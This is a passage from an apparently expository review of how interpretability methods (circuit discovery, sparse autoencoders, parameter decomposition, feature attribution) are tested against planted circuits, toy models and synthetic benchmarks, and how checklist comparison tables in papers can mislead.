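| Router | Attention head | Copies content from one position to another | 11 |

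Khan and colleagues then gave language models the circuits, some input-output examples and tools for experiments. Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes what it does and tests the proposal with an intervention. HyVE chose the right role for 67% to 79% of the components, depending on which of four language models it used.

Based on the table of roles, someone who called every MLP block a mapper and every attention head an aggregator, without looking at any model, would be right 104 times out of 163, or 64%. The weakest agent's 67% is barely better than this uninformed baseline. The written descriptions are a harder test, and scores on them ranged from 0.25 to 0.59 out of 1.

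Agents also had to state the overall task, and the best agent was correct for 83% of the circuits. But the agents had seen input-output examples, so some of this success may not have come from studying the circuit. Khan and colleagues ran Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, on 31 of the tasks. It named the task as accurately as HyVE when both used the same language model, although it intervened on the model being studied in only 15 cases. In four cases, it never loaded that model and used only the examples. The text-only baseline revealed the same weakness in tests of activation descriptions.

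Doing well on planted circuits did not guarantee doing well on a natural one. Khan and colleagues also tried three of the language models on a ten-component circuit for adding three numbers in Llama 3 8B. Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, but human raters judged only one of its ten descriptions of this circuit correct and seven wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got eight right and GPT-5.4 got six. This is a single circuit, and the reference answers came from Khan and colleagues' own experiments. Still, Gemini's main error was mistaking signals that merely accompanied the answer for causes of it, and a simple planted model may not provoke that error.

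### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Most circuits people want to find are in ordinary models, where faithfulness has to guide the search. To check whether it guides the search correctly, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* whether, when two circuits are the same size, the one that better reproduces the model's behaviour gets the higher faithfulness score.

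They used 14 tasks: ten InterpBench models and four tasks in small language models for which researchers had already proposed circuits by hand. The four are IOI, completing a year so that it comes after an earlier one, filling in Python documentation, and forming acronyms. For each circuit S, they computed faithfulness on 100 prompts as

F(S) = −average of KL(model's output ‖ circuit's output)

where KL is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. They then judged the circuit on 100 different prompts by Q(S), the percentage of answers on which the circuit agreed with the whole model, mistakes included. (For the year task, Q was the percentage of valid years.) Geng and colleagues call a pair misranked if the circuit with the lower Q has the higher F.

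To measure either quantity, researchers must replace the signals that enter the circuit from outside. They can use activations from another prompt (resampling), averages, or zeros. Geng and colleagues tried all three for F but always used resampling for Q.

They ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task and compared the circuits each method produced. The table shows how often pairs of circuits were misranked on the four language-model tasks. The number in brackets is the average loss in Q, in percentage points, from choosing the wrong circuit in a misranked pair.

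| Method | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-level subnetwork probing | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

The resampling column is the fairest test, because F and Q depend on the same kind of replacement there. Between 13.2% and 24.4% of the pairs were misranked, but the average loss was at most two points. Geng and colleagues judged 300 answers for a task with one answer per prompt, from 100 prompts with three replacements each, so one point is three answers. Many of the misranked pairs were close to ties, so picking the wrong circuit would usually have lost little.

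F and Q would also sometimes disagree even if both were measured perfectly, because they measure different things. Suppose a model gives "Mary" a probability of 55% and "John" 45%. One circuit gives them 49% and 51%, and another gives them 80% and 20%. The first has the better F because its KL is 0.007, compared with 0.159 for the second. The second has the better Q because only it favors "Mary", as the model does. It isn't obvious that the second circuit is the better account of the model. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the measures can disagree in this way, and they found misranking at similar rates when they replaced KL with two other scores.

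Geng and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from the planted circuits, where there is a reason independent of Q to trust one circuit over another. Instead of using a discovery method, they edited a reference circuit by removing some of its connections and adding the same number from outside it. On one InterpBench model, the planted circuit agreed with the whole model on 99.9% of answers. Yet measuring faithfulness with zeros misranked 71.7% of the comparisons between the planted circuit and an edited one, and the circuit with the better score was on average 61 points worse. Resampling misranked only 1.1% of the comparisons on that model.

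The planted circuits also support Q as a criterion. All ten had a Q above 97%, and Q generally fell as Geng and colleagues replaced more of a circuit. The hand-made circuits were less dependable. The one for Python documentation agreed with its model on only 34% of answers, and several methods found same-sized circuits that did better.

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to the replaced signals, because a component may behave differently without its usual inputs. To test this, they restored some of the model's original signals in 100 misranked pairs. In 96 cases they found a set that reversed the wrong ranking, both on the prompts used in the search and on new ones. The search could try up to 50 sets per pair, which made success easier, and they had chosen pairs that were consistently misranked. They also warn that the restored signals may give a circuit information it could not have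 computed. The experiment shows that the replacements contribute to misranking, but it doesn't provide a better score.

Q is also limited, as they state, because a circuit can give all the right answers without being the mechanism the model uses. So for the ordinary language models, the study shows that two measures of behaviour disagree, and neither can show which circuit a model uses.

### How a tie can create a shared circuit

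Researchers also use circuits to compare models, for instance to check whether two models solve a task the same way. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, examined such comparisons in models they had trained to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They wrote the rules of the proofs, so they knew which tasks combined which simpler ones, although they planted no circuit.

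They compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were fixed at zero. For each model, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in the circuit, then measured overlap as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. The average overlap was 0.666, equivalent to two lists sharing eight of their ten heads. The two models appeared to use much the same circuit.

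Many heads had equal scores, however, and the software had broken ties by taking whichever head came first in its numbering. Since it numbered both models' heads in the same order, it tended to pick the same ones. When Sheng and Fu kept the same circuits and scores but broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, equivalent to sharing about half a head.

High overlap between repeated extractions on the same model can also be misleading. Groups of connections overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80 from one run to the next, but in the 75% sparse model, random groups of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77. Some conclusions held up. When Sheng and Fu ranked several training regimes by the size of the resulting circuits, the order stayed the same whether or not they merged two of the inputs to each attention head. They recommend that researchers report how they extracted a circuit, how they broke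 ties and how much overlap to expect by chance.

In ordinary language models, the circuit found can depend more on the method than on the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks from five models, using EAP-IG and relevance patching. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

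The circuits that EAP-IG found were also barely specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. When Li and Subramani worked with single neurons instead of whole heads and MLP blocks, the circuits became task-specific but shared few neurons across examples. An InterpBench model performs only one task, so a method that always returns the same all-purpose components could pass its test undetected.

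### The choices that remain

With a planted circuit, authors who propose a method can't choose the right answer or adjust a threshold until their method gets a tick. But someone still has to decide how to specify the circuit. InterpBench specifies which components are in a circuit, and Geng and colleagues needed to know which connections are. For one model, the planted circuit was listed as 30 connections. To make the circuit behave exactly as it does when InterpBench runs it, they had to keep every connection leaving its components, 587 in total. A method that returned only the 30 connections would be correct according to the shorter list but would miss most of the longer one.

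The choice of test models is also still open. Tan and colleagues wanted to train on some InterpBench circuits and test on others, so they looked for duplicates among 84 of the models. They dropped 48 because their circuits matched those of eight others when connections were counted as the benchmark counts them. This means two-thirds of the models share eight circuits. The programs may compute different things, but if a method happens to suit one of those eight circuits, that single success could be counted many times.

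Making new test models is difficult. Tan and colleagues applied the InterpBench training procedure to 30 more programs. In 21 cases the trained model failed to reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs, and one program did not compile in time, which left eight. If complicated programs fail more often, a benchmark built only from the successes will be easier than one that covers all the original programs.

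Authors can also choose how to score. Tan and colleagues proposed two methods, the trained network and an adaptation of an existing tool called PGExplainer, and compared them with the five methods from the InterpBench paper. They computed AUROC in two ways. Their main results follow MIB and use circuits of ten fixed sizes, and an appendix uses every possible threshold. The median AUROC put the methods in a different order each time:

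| Rank | Ten fixed sizes | All thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | EAP-IG | ACDC (0.979) |
| 2 | **PGExplainer adaptation** (0.950) | EAP-IG (0.975) |
| 3 | **Trained network** (0.946) | EAP (0.960) |
| 4 | | **Trained network** (0.945) |
| 5 | | **PGExplainer adaptation** (0.887) |

Their own methods, in bold, came second and third under the rule they treat as primary, and fourth and fifth under the other. They sensibly prefer the primary rule because it judges every method on circuits of the same sizes, and they publish both sets of results. ACDC and subnetwork probing also had far fewer points on their curves in the second version. But a team could report only one of these columns without saying anything false about its methods. Rankings in bioinformatics shifted similarly when researchers changed the accuracy measure.

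EAP did much better in one test with planted circuits than in another. Gupta and colleagues found that it performed poorly, but in the all-thresholds column of Tan and colleagues' results, it beat both forms of subnetwork probing by about 0.1. The two teams used different sets of 16 models, and Tan and colleagues chose some of each method's settings on separate validation models. Either difference could explain why the results disagree.

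Finally, the benchmark's makers decide how realistic the models are, which limits the methods anyone can test. Gupta and colleagues did not evaluate sparse autoencoders on InterpBench, because each model performs one small task and has too few features for the results to mean much.

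## Toy models with known features and mechanisms

Testing a sparse autoencoder against a known answer requires a model with many features, preferably more features than dimensions. In language models, a layer with a few thousand dimensions appears to represent far more concepts than that, which researchers call superposition. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues built a toy model small enough to show how superposition works.

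### Five features in two dimensions

The toy model takes a list of features x, most of them zero, squeezes it into fewer numbers with a matrix W, and tries to rebuild the list:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and b is a list of constants. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. The researchers choose the features, so they know what an interpretability method should find.

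With five features and two dimensions, the columns of W often form a regular pentagon. If each column has length 1, the dot product is 0.31 for neighbouring columns and −0.81 for non-neighbouring ones. When only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, WᵀWx is (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). Setting every entry of b to −0.31 and applying the ReLU gives (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0), which removes the interference but also reduces the strength of feature 1.

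This fails completely if features 1 and 3 are active together, because the output is then 0.31 for feature 2 and zero for everything else. But superposition still works because the features are rare. If each is independently active 5% of the time, two or more are active together only about 2% of the time.

To score a method, researchers match each direction it finds to a true one by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A direction 10 degrees from feature 1 has a similarity of 0.98 with it and 0.47 with the nearer neighbour, so it matches feature 1. A second direction, 10 degrees away on the other side, also matches feature 1. If researchers can use each true feature only once, they must match the second direction to a neighbour with a similarity of 0.47, and the average similarity drops from 0.98 to 0.73.

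High similarity is also easy to get by chance in two dimensions. Every direction in the plane is within 36 degrees of a corner of the pentagon, so even a random direction has a similarity of at least 0.81 with its nearest feature.

### Splitting weights instead of activations

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, used this toy model and two others to test Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). A sparse autoencoder splits up a network's activations, whereas APD splits up its weights. It looks for components that add up to the original weights:

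θ ≈ P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

For each input, APD estimates how much each component affects the output and keeps only the most influential ones. It then runs the network with just those components and trains them to match the original network's output. A further penalty favours simple components, which read from and write to few directions.

In the superposition model, a column of W matters only when its feature is active, so the expected answer is one component per feature, containing that feature's column and zeros elsewhere. Braun and colleagues call these matrices "reasonable candidates" for the true mechanisms, so the expected answer depends on an argument even in this toy model.

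| Toy model | Task | What APD recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Rebuild 5 features from 2 dimensions, or 40 from 10 | Almost exact directions (average similarity 0.998 and 0.996), with columns 7% to 11% too short |
| Compressed computation | Compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs, using 50 neurons | A component for each input, though some partly handled a second input |
| Cross-layer | The same task, with 25 neurons in each of two layers | Components spanning both layers, more of which handled two inputs |

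The similarity scores alone don't show that APD separated the features. For each column of W, the measure takes the best match in any component, so a single undivided copy of W would score a perfect 1. The plots of individual components are better evidence, since they show that each component corresponds to one feature. Standard ways of factoring a matrix couldn't have produced this result, because they find at most two components in a two-dimensional layer.

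For the compressed computation model, Braun and colleagues also switched off half of the components at a time. The error rose only a little when they left on the components for the active inputs, but a lot when they didn't.

Knowing the true mechanisms made it possible to tune APD until it found them. Braun and colleagues say that APD often needed extensive tuning, and for the model with five features in two dimensions they changed how it estimates influence, which didn't help elsewhere. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey later wrote in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) that APD finds the true mechanisms only within a very narrow range of settings. One setting is the expected number of active components per input, which nobody would know for a real model. The toy results therefore show that APD can find the true mechanisms, but not that it would do so for someone who didn't already know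 them.

Braun and colleagues compare APD in prose with sparse autoencoders and with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. One of their main complaints is feature splitting, in which a larger autoencoder breaks the same concept into ever finer features. They imagine a layer that only applies one linear map. A transcoder could keep adding features to describe the layer more sparsely, but APD's components must add up to the original weights, so one component would be the best solution.

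In a checklist table, this would probably become a tick under "No feature splitting", and readers wouldn't know that it came from a thought experiment. The prose also gives what would have been APD's worst entry in the table. Braun and colleagues say that APD is suitable only for toy models because it takes so much compute and is so sensitive to settings.

### A disputed answer key

The compressed computation model was trained to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. A naive solution is to compute 50 of the functions perfectly and ignore the rest. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, each ignored ReLU(x) has an average squared error of 1/6, so the average over all 100 functions is 0.083. The trained network did better, and it treated all 100 inputs about equally. Braun and colleagues coined the term "compressed computation" because they suspected that this might differ from true computation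 in superposition, and their experiments hadn't settled whether it did.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the network's design. They first published the work as a forum post in June 2025. The network uses a fixed random matrix E to give each input its own direction in a 1,000-dimensional space, and reads the output back with Eᵀ. A direct path also carries the inputs past the neurons. Because the random directions are not quite perpendicular, this path delivers EᵀEx, which is x plus a little of every other input. The target is x + ReLU(x), so the neurons have to supply

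ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − EᵀE

The matrix M mixes the inputs, and nobody had intended it to be part of the task. Bhagat and colleagues tested its importance in three ways:

- **Removing it:** without M, the trained network no longer beat the naive solution on sparse inputs.
- **Scaling it:** with a random M, the error fell as the entries grew, until their standard deviation reached about 0.03, and then rose again.
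- **Taking it away later:** when a network trained with M continued training without it, the error immediately returned to the naive level.

The last test rules out the original team's hypothesis that the mixing only helped training. M likely makes the task easier because without it, all 100 functions matter equally, so ignoring any 50 adds the same error. With M, some combinations of inputs matter more than others, and 50 neurons can cover the important ones. Consistent with this, the network preserved about 50 of the directions that M makes most important and mostly ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues built a network by hand from M alone, which also beat the naive solution but did worse than the trained network. They say they haven't fully explained how the trained one works.

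The criticism came partly from the original team. Stefan Heimersheim, a core contributor to the APD paper, supervised the follow-up, and the forum post thanks two other APD researchers for feedback. In the same month, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* again used the model as a test case with known mechanisms. One of its developers later agreed, in an online discussion, that the model was a worse testbed than the team had hoped.

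APD's components may still describe the network well, since they passed the test of switching off half of them at a time. But the experiment is no longer good evidence that APD can untangle computation in superposition, because the researchers chose the task and inferred the mechanism from the network's low error, whereas training with a planted circuit pushes the model to follow a particular mechanism. The result on the superposition model doesn't depend on the disputed claim.

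### Repairing the toy model

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the direct path, so that M was zero. They first trained the network on squared errors, and it learned the naive solution, as Bhagat and colleagues had reported. They then trained it on the fourth power of the errors.

Suppose a network can either get half of its outputs exactly right and miss the others by 1, or miss every output by 0.75. The mean squared error is 0.50 for the first option and 0.56 for the second, so training favours neglecting half the outputs. If the errors are raised to the fourth power instead, the averages are 0.50 and 0.32, and training favours sharing the neurons. A commenter on the 2025 post had suggested a loss of this kind, which penalises large errors more heavily.

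The new network computed all 100 functions about equally well, and its loss was about 1/26 of the loss of the best solution without superposition. All five powers above two that the researchers tried gave similar results, so the power of four isn't special.

They also worked out the mechanism. Each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 of these sets. When they moved one input's activations onto another input's set of the same size, the network's strongest output was always the one for the second input. Once the sets are fixed, a description with only three numbers gives a loss 13% above the trained network's. They plan to use the model to test parameter decomposition and other methods, with an answer key that comes from examining the network as well as from its task.

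### From toy models to a language model

The successors to APD split each weight matrix into pieces that each read from one direction and write to one direction. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied the latest version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. For each input, VPD predicts which pieces are unnecessary. Training then removes those pieces in random combinations and in combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible. About 10,000 pieces remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in a text.

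A language model has no answer key, so Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with two kinds of transcoder. They replaced parts of the model with each method's reconstruction and measured how much worse it became at predicting text. A method does well if it uses few active elements and causes little damage. But one transcoder feature can affect several layers, while VPD needs pieces from two matrices to cover one MLP block, so it isn't obvious what to count. They therefore used three definitions of sparsity:

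- active elements per module, which for VPD means per weight matrix
- active elements used to reconstruct each MLP block's output
- total parameters in the active elements

VPD had the better trade-off under all three ways of counting active elements, but Bushnaq and colleagues concede that the comparison is arguably "somewhat unfair to activation-based methods". VPD's training aims to preserve the whole model's output, which is close to what the test measures. Transcoders normally learn to reproduce each layer's activations, and small errors there can have large effects on the output. Using three counts doesn't remove VPD's training advantage, because it affects all of them.

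They also ran the comparison with matched training goals, and VPD no longer led on every test. Its remaining advantage was that it held up better than the transcoders when the test differed from the training goal.

A tick under "Better trade-off than transcoders" would have been accurate for the first comparison. From the concession, readers can learn which method the test favours and why, so they know to look for the matched comparison and can see which part of the claim still holds there. But they have to read past the section's heading, which states the better trade-off without qualification, and the details of the matched comparison are in an appendix.

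Bushnaq and colleagues also report how much of the model VPD captures. When unnecessary pieces were removed at random, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 27% of its training. The reconstruction was fairly robust when a 20-step search chose the most damaging removals it could find, but not when the search ran for 160 steps. They add that complete robustness may not be desirable.

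### Thousands of synthetic features

Researchers test sparse autoencoders against known answers by using artificial activations, which they make by adding up known feature directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, put 16,384 features into 768 dimensions. For realism, they made some features much rarer than others, let some occur together, and arranged many in hierarchies where one feature implies another, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". They trained five types of autoencoder with 4,096 features each and scored them by matching their features one-to-one with the known ones.

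Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn general features before specific ones, recovered the true features best. As detectors of those features, they reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for probes trained on labelled examples. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose their active features one at a time, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features more tightly, Matching Pursuit's reconstruction improved while its recovery got worse. Matching Pursuit would therefore score well in a table column for reconstruction quality despite its poor feature recovery.

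Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that these results match those on language models. In both settings, Matryoshka autoencoders do well on practical tests despite poor reconstruction, Matching Pursuit autoencoders reconstruct well but do poorly on those tests, and two other popular types, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, are nearly equal. The agreement is encouraging, but it covers a few broad patterns and doesn't rest on a statistical comparison of full rankings.

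Korznikov and colleagues, whose partly random autoencoders did almost as well as trained ones, got different results in a synthetic test with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and no hierarchy. When some features were much rarer than others, Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU each recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while a type called TopK recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200.

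*SynthSAEBench* didn't include TopK, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other about which design performs best, but Matryoshka doesn't lead in the second. The hierarchy could explain this, since Matryoshka autoencoders are built for it, but the overall pattern held when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the hierarchy's depth. The studies also differ in how tightly they packed the features and in whether the autoencoder was large enough to represent them all. Nobody knows which settings best resemble a language model, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge. They present their benchmark as a minimum requirement, because a design that fails when the features are simple directions by construction is unlikely to work on a real model.

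It is also hard to say which language-model ranking a synthetic benchmark ought to match. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined the scores in SAEBench, a widely used test suite that he had helped to write. He recreated three of its tests on the synthetic data, ran them on 35 autoencoders, and checked whether those that had recovered more true features scored higher:

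- **Sparse probing** trains a classifier on a few of the autoencoder's features.
- **Targeted probe perturbation** deletes the features most important for recognising one class, and checks that recognition of other classes doesn't suffer.
- **Spurious correlation removal** starts with a deliberately biased classifier, such as one trained where all the doctors are men, and measures how much bias disappears when someone deletes the features linked to gender.

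Each test has a setting for how many features to use or delete. These are the rank correlations with true recovery, where 1 is perfect agreement and −1 is a reversed order:

| Test | Few features | Many features |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, combined concepts | 0.48 (1 feature) | 0.87 (16 features) |
| Targeted probe perturbation | −0.03 (10 features) | 0.60 (500 features) |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.65 (10 features) | −0.64 (500 features) |

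Chanin also included a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features. On spurious correlation removal, at the usual setting of 10, it scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. A researcher who didn't know the true features would have concluded that those 11 were better. Chanin couldn't check the usual interpretability score this way, because synthetic features have no meaning for a language model to describe.

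On a real language model, the scores agreed moderately in how they ranked four very different autoencoders, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. For four variants of one design, the average was 0.08, so the ranking depended almost entirely on the choice of score. On several scores, a different variant came first each time the four were retrained from new random starting points. Papers that propose a new autoencoder often rely on differences about as small as those between these variants.

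## What makes a checklist table informative

When scores disagree as much as those for sparse autoencoders, a plain fact about a method can be more useful than another score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) compares methods that give each part of an input, such as a word or a pixel, a share of the credit for a model's prediction. Integrated Gradients uses gradients, so it requires access to the model's internals. KernelSHAP requires only sending the model altered inputs and reading the outputs. Someone who can reach a model only through a company's website can therefore use KernelSHAP but not Integrated Gradients, whatever their benchmark scores. Whether a method needs labelled examples is just as decisive for someone who has none.

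Authors who fill in a checklist table also have to make specific claims. In prose, they can write that earlier methods "often struggle with scale" without saying which methods or what scale. A table of six methods and five properties contains 30 separate claims, and anyone who knows one of the methods can dispute its row. Two teams gave AgentHarm opposite marks, and the disagreement is easy to spot because both had to fill in the cell.

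This defence works well for columns about what a method requires, but less well for columns such as "Reliable", which depend on a threshold. It doesn't justify the selection of columns.

### Choosing the columns

Writing down the columns before finishing the method helps readers only if the team also publishes the list, so that they can check it.

There is some evidence on planning ahead, but it comes from measured comparisons rather than checklist tables. The only registered study of a SMOTE-style method was also the only one that didn't report a win, although registration may not be the reason. The survival benchmark that Nießl and colleagues reanalysed is less encouraging. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields*, which shares authors with that benchmark, explains that the team specified much of the design in advance, including the data sets and methods.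 The team still had to make other choices along the way, and the reanalysis showed how much such choices could change the ranking. Similarly, a team that registers the heading "Runs on large models" would also need to register what counts as large.

The same paper argues that authors can rarely give a confirmatory test of their own new method, meaning a rigorous test of a hypothesis they stated beforehand. It gives three reasons:

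- Nobody has any earlier evidence about the method from which to plan such a test.
- The authors prefer their own method and know it better than its rivals.
- They may have used the test data, or knowledge of it, while building the method.

Checklist tables have an equivalent of the last problem. A team that designed its method around a property already knows what its own cell in that column will contain.

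Of 115 recent biostatistics articles in the paper's survey, 106 evaluated a method they also proposed. Only one stated explicit hypotheses, though authors often described their results as "expected". The paper describes exploratory work as just as valuable as confirmatory work and asks authors to label it as exploratory. It also suggests that journals encourage authors to describe the trial and error behind a new method. A checklist paper could do this with a sentence listing the columns the team added after the method worked. The paper doesn't test whether its recommendations improve anything.

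Authors can also borrow columns, as *Logical Induction* does, but borrowed columns can favour an older method. Sarpong and Commey take six of their nine properties from the 2017 paper that introduced Integrated Gradients, and Integrated Gradients has all six. Another property, consistency, comes from the work that introduced KernelSHAP and its relative TreeSHAP, and only methods based on Shapley values (a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players) get any credit for it. A table that used only one of these sources would have favoured the methods introduced there. Sarpong and Commey combine them, and no method in their table has all nine properties unconditionally.

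Researchers could instead get the columns from users, who know what access and data they have and what they want to do with the result. At present, researchers may know little about what users need. Sarpong and Commey list it as an open problem which of these mathematical properties people want in an explanation, and whether they make an explanation more useful.

A simpler remedy is to include columns that the paper's own method fails. In the earlier calculation with eight rivals, a team that listed only its method's five properties had a 78% chance of dominating them all. Suppose it adds one property that its method lacks and that each rival has with probability 1/2. The new method now dominates a rival only if the rival also lacks that property and misses at least one of the other five. The chance that this is true of all eight is

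(1/2 × 31/32)⁸ ≈ 0.003

One cross therefore cuts the chance from 78% to 0.3%. The drop is much smaller if few rivals have the added property. If only one in ten has it, the chance is still (0.9 × 31/32)⁸, or about 33%, and if none can have it, the chance stays at 78%. A cross in the paper's own row is a real concession only if some rival has a tick in the same column.

### A table with four kinds of mark

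Better marks address a different fault, which is that a tick can cover very different situations. Sarpong and Commey's main table has four kinds of entry:

- **✓** means that the method has the property unconditionally, under the assumptions of its original paper.
- **○** means that it has the property only under some condition, such as a particular type of network or an unlimited number of samples.
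- **A blank** means that it doesn't have the property in general.
- **N/A** means that the property doesn't apply to the kind of output the method produces.

An appendix gives reasons for the marks, method by method. One of the columns is completeness, which requires the credits to add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a reference input, such as a blank image. These are five of the entries, with the reasons in shortened form:

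| Method | Completeness | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | ✓ | Follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus |
| Gradient × input | ○ | Holds only if the model is linear |
| LIME | ○ | Holds only with the weighting that KernelSHAP uses |
| SmoothGrad | (blank) | Does not hold |
| Anchors | N/A | Produces a rule, not a number for each feature |

In a table with only ticks and crosses, a tick for LIME would credit it with a property it has only when it works like KernelSHAP. Anchors would probably get a cross, which would make its different kind of output look like a defect.

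The circles also affect which method seems better. Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP both have unconditional ticks for six properties and differ on the other three:

| Property | Integrated Gradients | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | (blank) | ○ |
| Monotonicity | (blank) | ○ |
| Continuity | ✓ | ○ |

Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the feature's credit doesn't fall. Monotonicity is a related property. Continuity means that the credits don't jump when the input changes slightly. With the original marks, neither KernelSHAP nor Integrated Gradients dominates the other. If every circle became a tick, KernelSHAP would have all nine properties and would dominate Integrated Gradients. If the circles became crosses instead, Integrated Gradients would have KernelSHAP's six properties plus continuity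 and would dominate KernelSHAP.

Readers still need the appendix because some circles represent stronger results than others. KernelSHAP gets a circle for consistency because it estimates credits from a sample of altered inputs, and small samples can produce violations. Users can reduce this problem by taking more samples. The circle for gradient × input is much weaker because it applies to linear models, which few people need an attribution method to understand.

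Some ticks need a qualification too. FullGrad has a tick for completeness, but Sarpong and Commey explain elsewhere that its credits add up to the model's whole output, not to the difference between that output and the output for a reference input. Even when a method fully deserves its tick for completeness, its explanation can depend heavily on the reference input. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and both are 1. If the reference input is (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each input a credit of 1/2. If it is (1, 0), x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1. The explanations are quite different, although the credits add up to the required total of 1 both times. Sarpong and Commey therefore ask researchers who report attributions to state the reference input, as one of ten items on a reporting checklist.

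### Keeping tests apart from proofs

Sarpong and Commey put experimental results in a separate table because a test result applies to a particular implementation and data set, whereas a mathematical property follows from the method's formula. In a combined table, a theorem and a single experiment would get the same tick. One test replaces a model's trained weights with random ones. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't be describing what the model learned. Guided backpropagation, which highlights parts of an image, fails this test, and Integrated Gradients passes.

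The second table names a source for each result, which makes unsupported marks easier to find. A summary table earlier in the paper has a "pass" for FullGrad on the random-weights test, but the sourced table has no row for FullGrad. The method may well pass, but the sourced table doesn't show who tested it. A blank in the main table means that a method lacks the property, while a blank in the table of tests means only that the authors make no claim. Filling the blanks in the table of tests with "untested" would prevent confusion.

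Even when the marks are careful, the choice of columns can favour the new paper, as another table in the same paper shows. It compares the survey with ten earlier ones on eight points, and only the new survey has a full row. Sarpong and Commey give a tick only if a survey has at least a section or subsection on the topic, and they decided doubtful cases in favour of the earlier surveys. They also note in the caption that the last row describes the paper's scope and isn't a quality ranking. These are good safeguards against unfair marks, but two of the columns, "Axiom matrix" and "Checklist", are among the new survey's three main contributions, and no earlier survey has a mark in either.

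Readers can also check the main table for missing columns. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can combine linearity, completeness and a certain kind of faithfulness to the model. The table has columns for linearity and completeness but none for that kind of faithfulness. Integrated Gradients has ticks for both, so it would need a cross in the missing column.

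Asking what people would do if none of the listed methods existed can help identify missing rows. For the Patchscopes table, the missing row would have been plain prompting.

### Asking rival authors

Researchers who developed a rival method are well placed to notice a wrong mark in its row, but if they don't reply when asked to check it, the row may still be wrong. When McGreivy and Hakim contacted authors for their survey of fluid simulation, most didn't answer, but the few replies led to corrections.

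Rival researchers also have a reason to suggest columns that a paper's own method would fail. Their suggestions will be biased too, but against that method, and the paper can explain why it rejects a suggestion.

*On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research* recommends working with researchers who know the less familiar methods. It also recommends blinding, so that the people running an evaluation don't know which method is which. Blinding would be difficult for a checklist table, because anyone who reads a method's paper to fill in its row will know whose method it is.

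### Columns from a language model

A language model might choose neutral columns, since it has no method of its own to promote. Wang, Ou and colleagues (2025) used a benchmark, arXiv2Table, to test how well models build literature-review tables. It contains 1,957 tables from the ArxivDIGESTables collection. For each table, a model receives a set of papers, some of them irrelevant, and a request such as "compare these forest datasets so that I can choose one". It has to select the relevant papers, choose the columns and fill in the cells.

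With GPT-4o and the team's best basic procedure, the generated tables included 59% of the original authors' columns, and 52% of the generated columns matched one of the authors'. A cruder procedure, which made a table for each paper and then merged the tables, included more of the authors' columns (68%), mainly because it generated more columns, only 34% of which matched. GPT-5.1 did slightly better than GPT-4o with the team's procedure.

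Wang and colleagues give two examples of model-generated tables that went wrong. In the first, the original table compared two image collections by task, number of categories and evaluation metric. The model left out the evaluation metric and added the average number of images per subject. In the second, the original table grouped nine papers on visual dialogue by the problem they addressed and described each approach. The model produced seven columns, including "Model type", which had the entry "Generative" in eight of the nine rows and "Generative and Discriminative" in the other.

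The model also added a results column. In seven of the nine rows, it wrote that the method had reached the state of the art or improved on earlier methods. These are the kind of favourable claims authors make about their own work, though the model had no stake in any of the methods.

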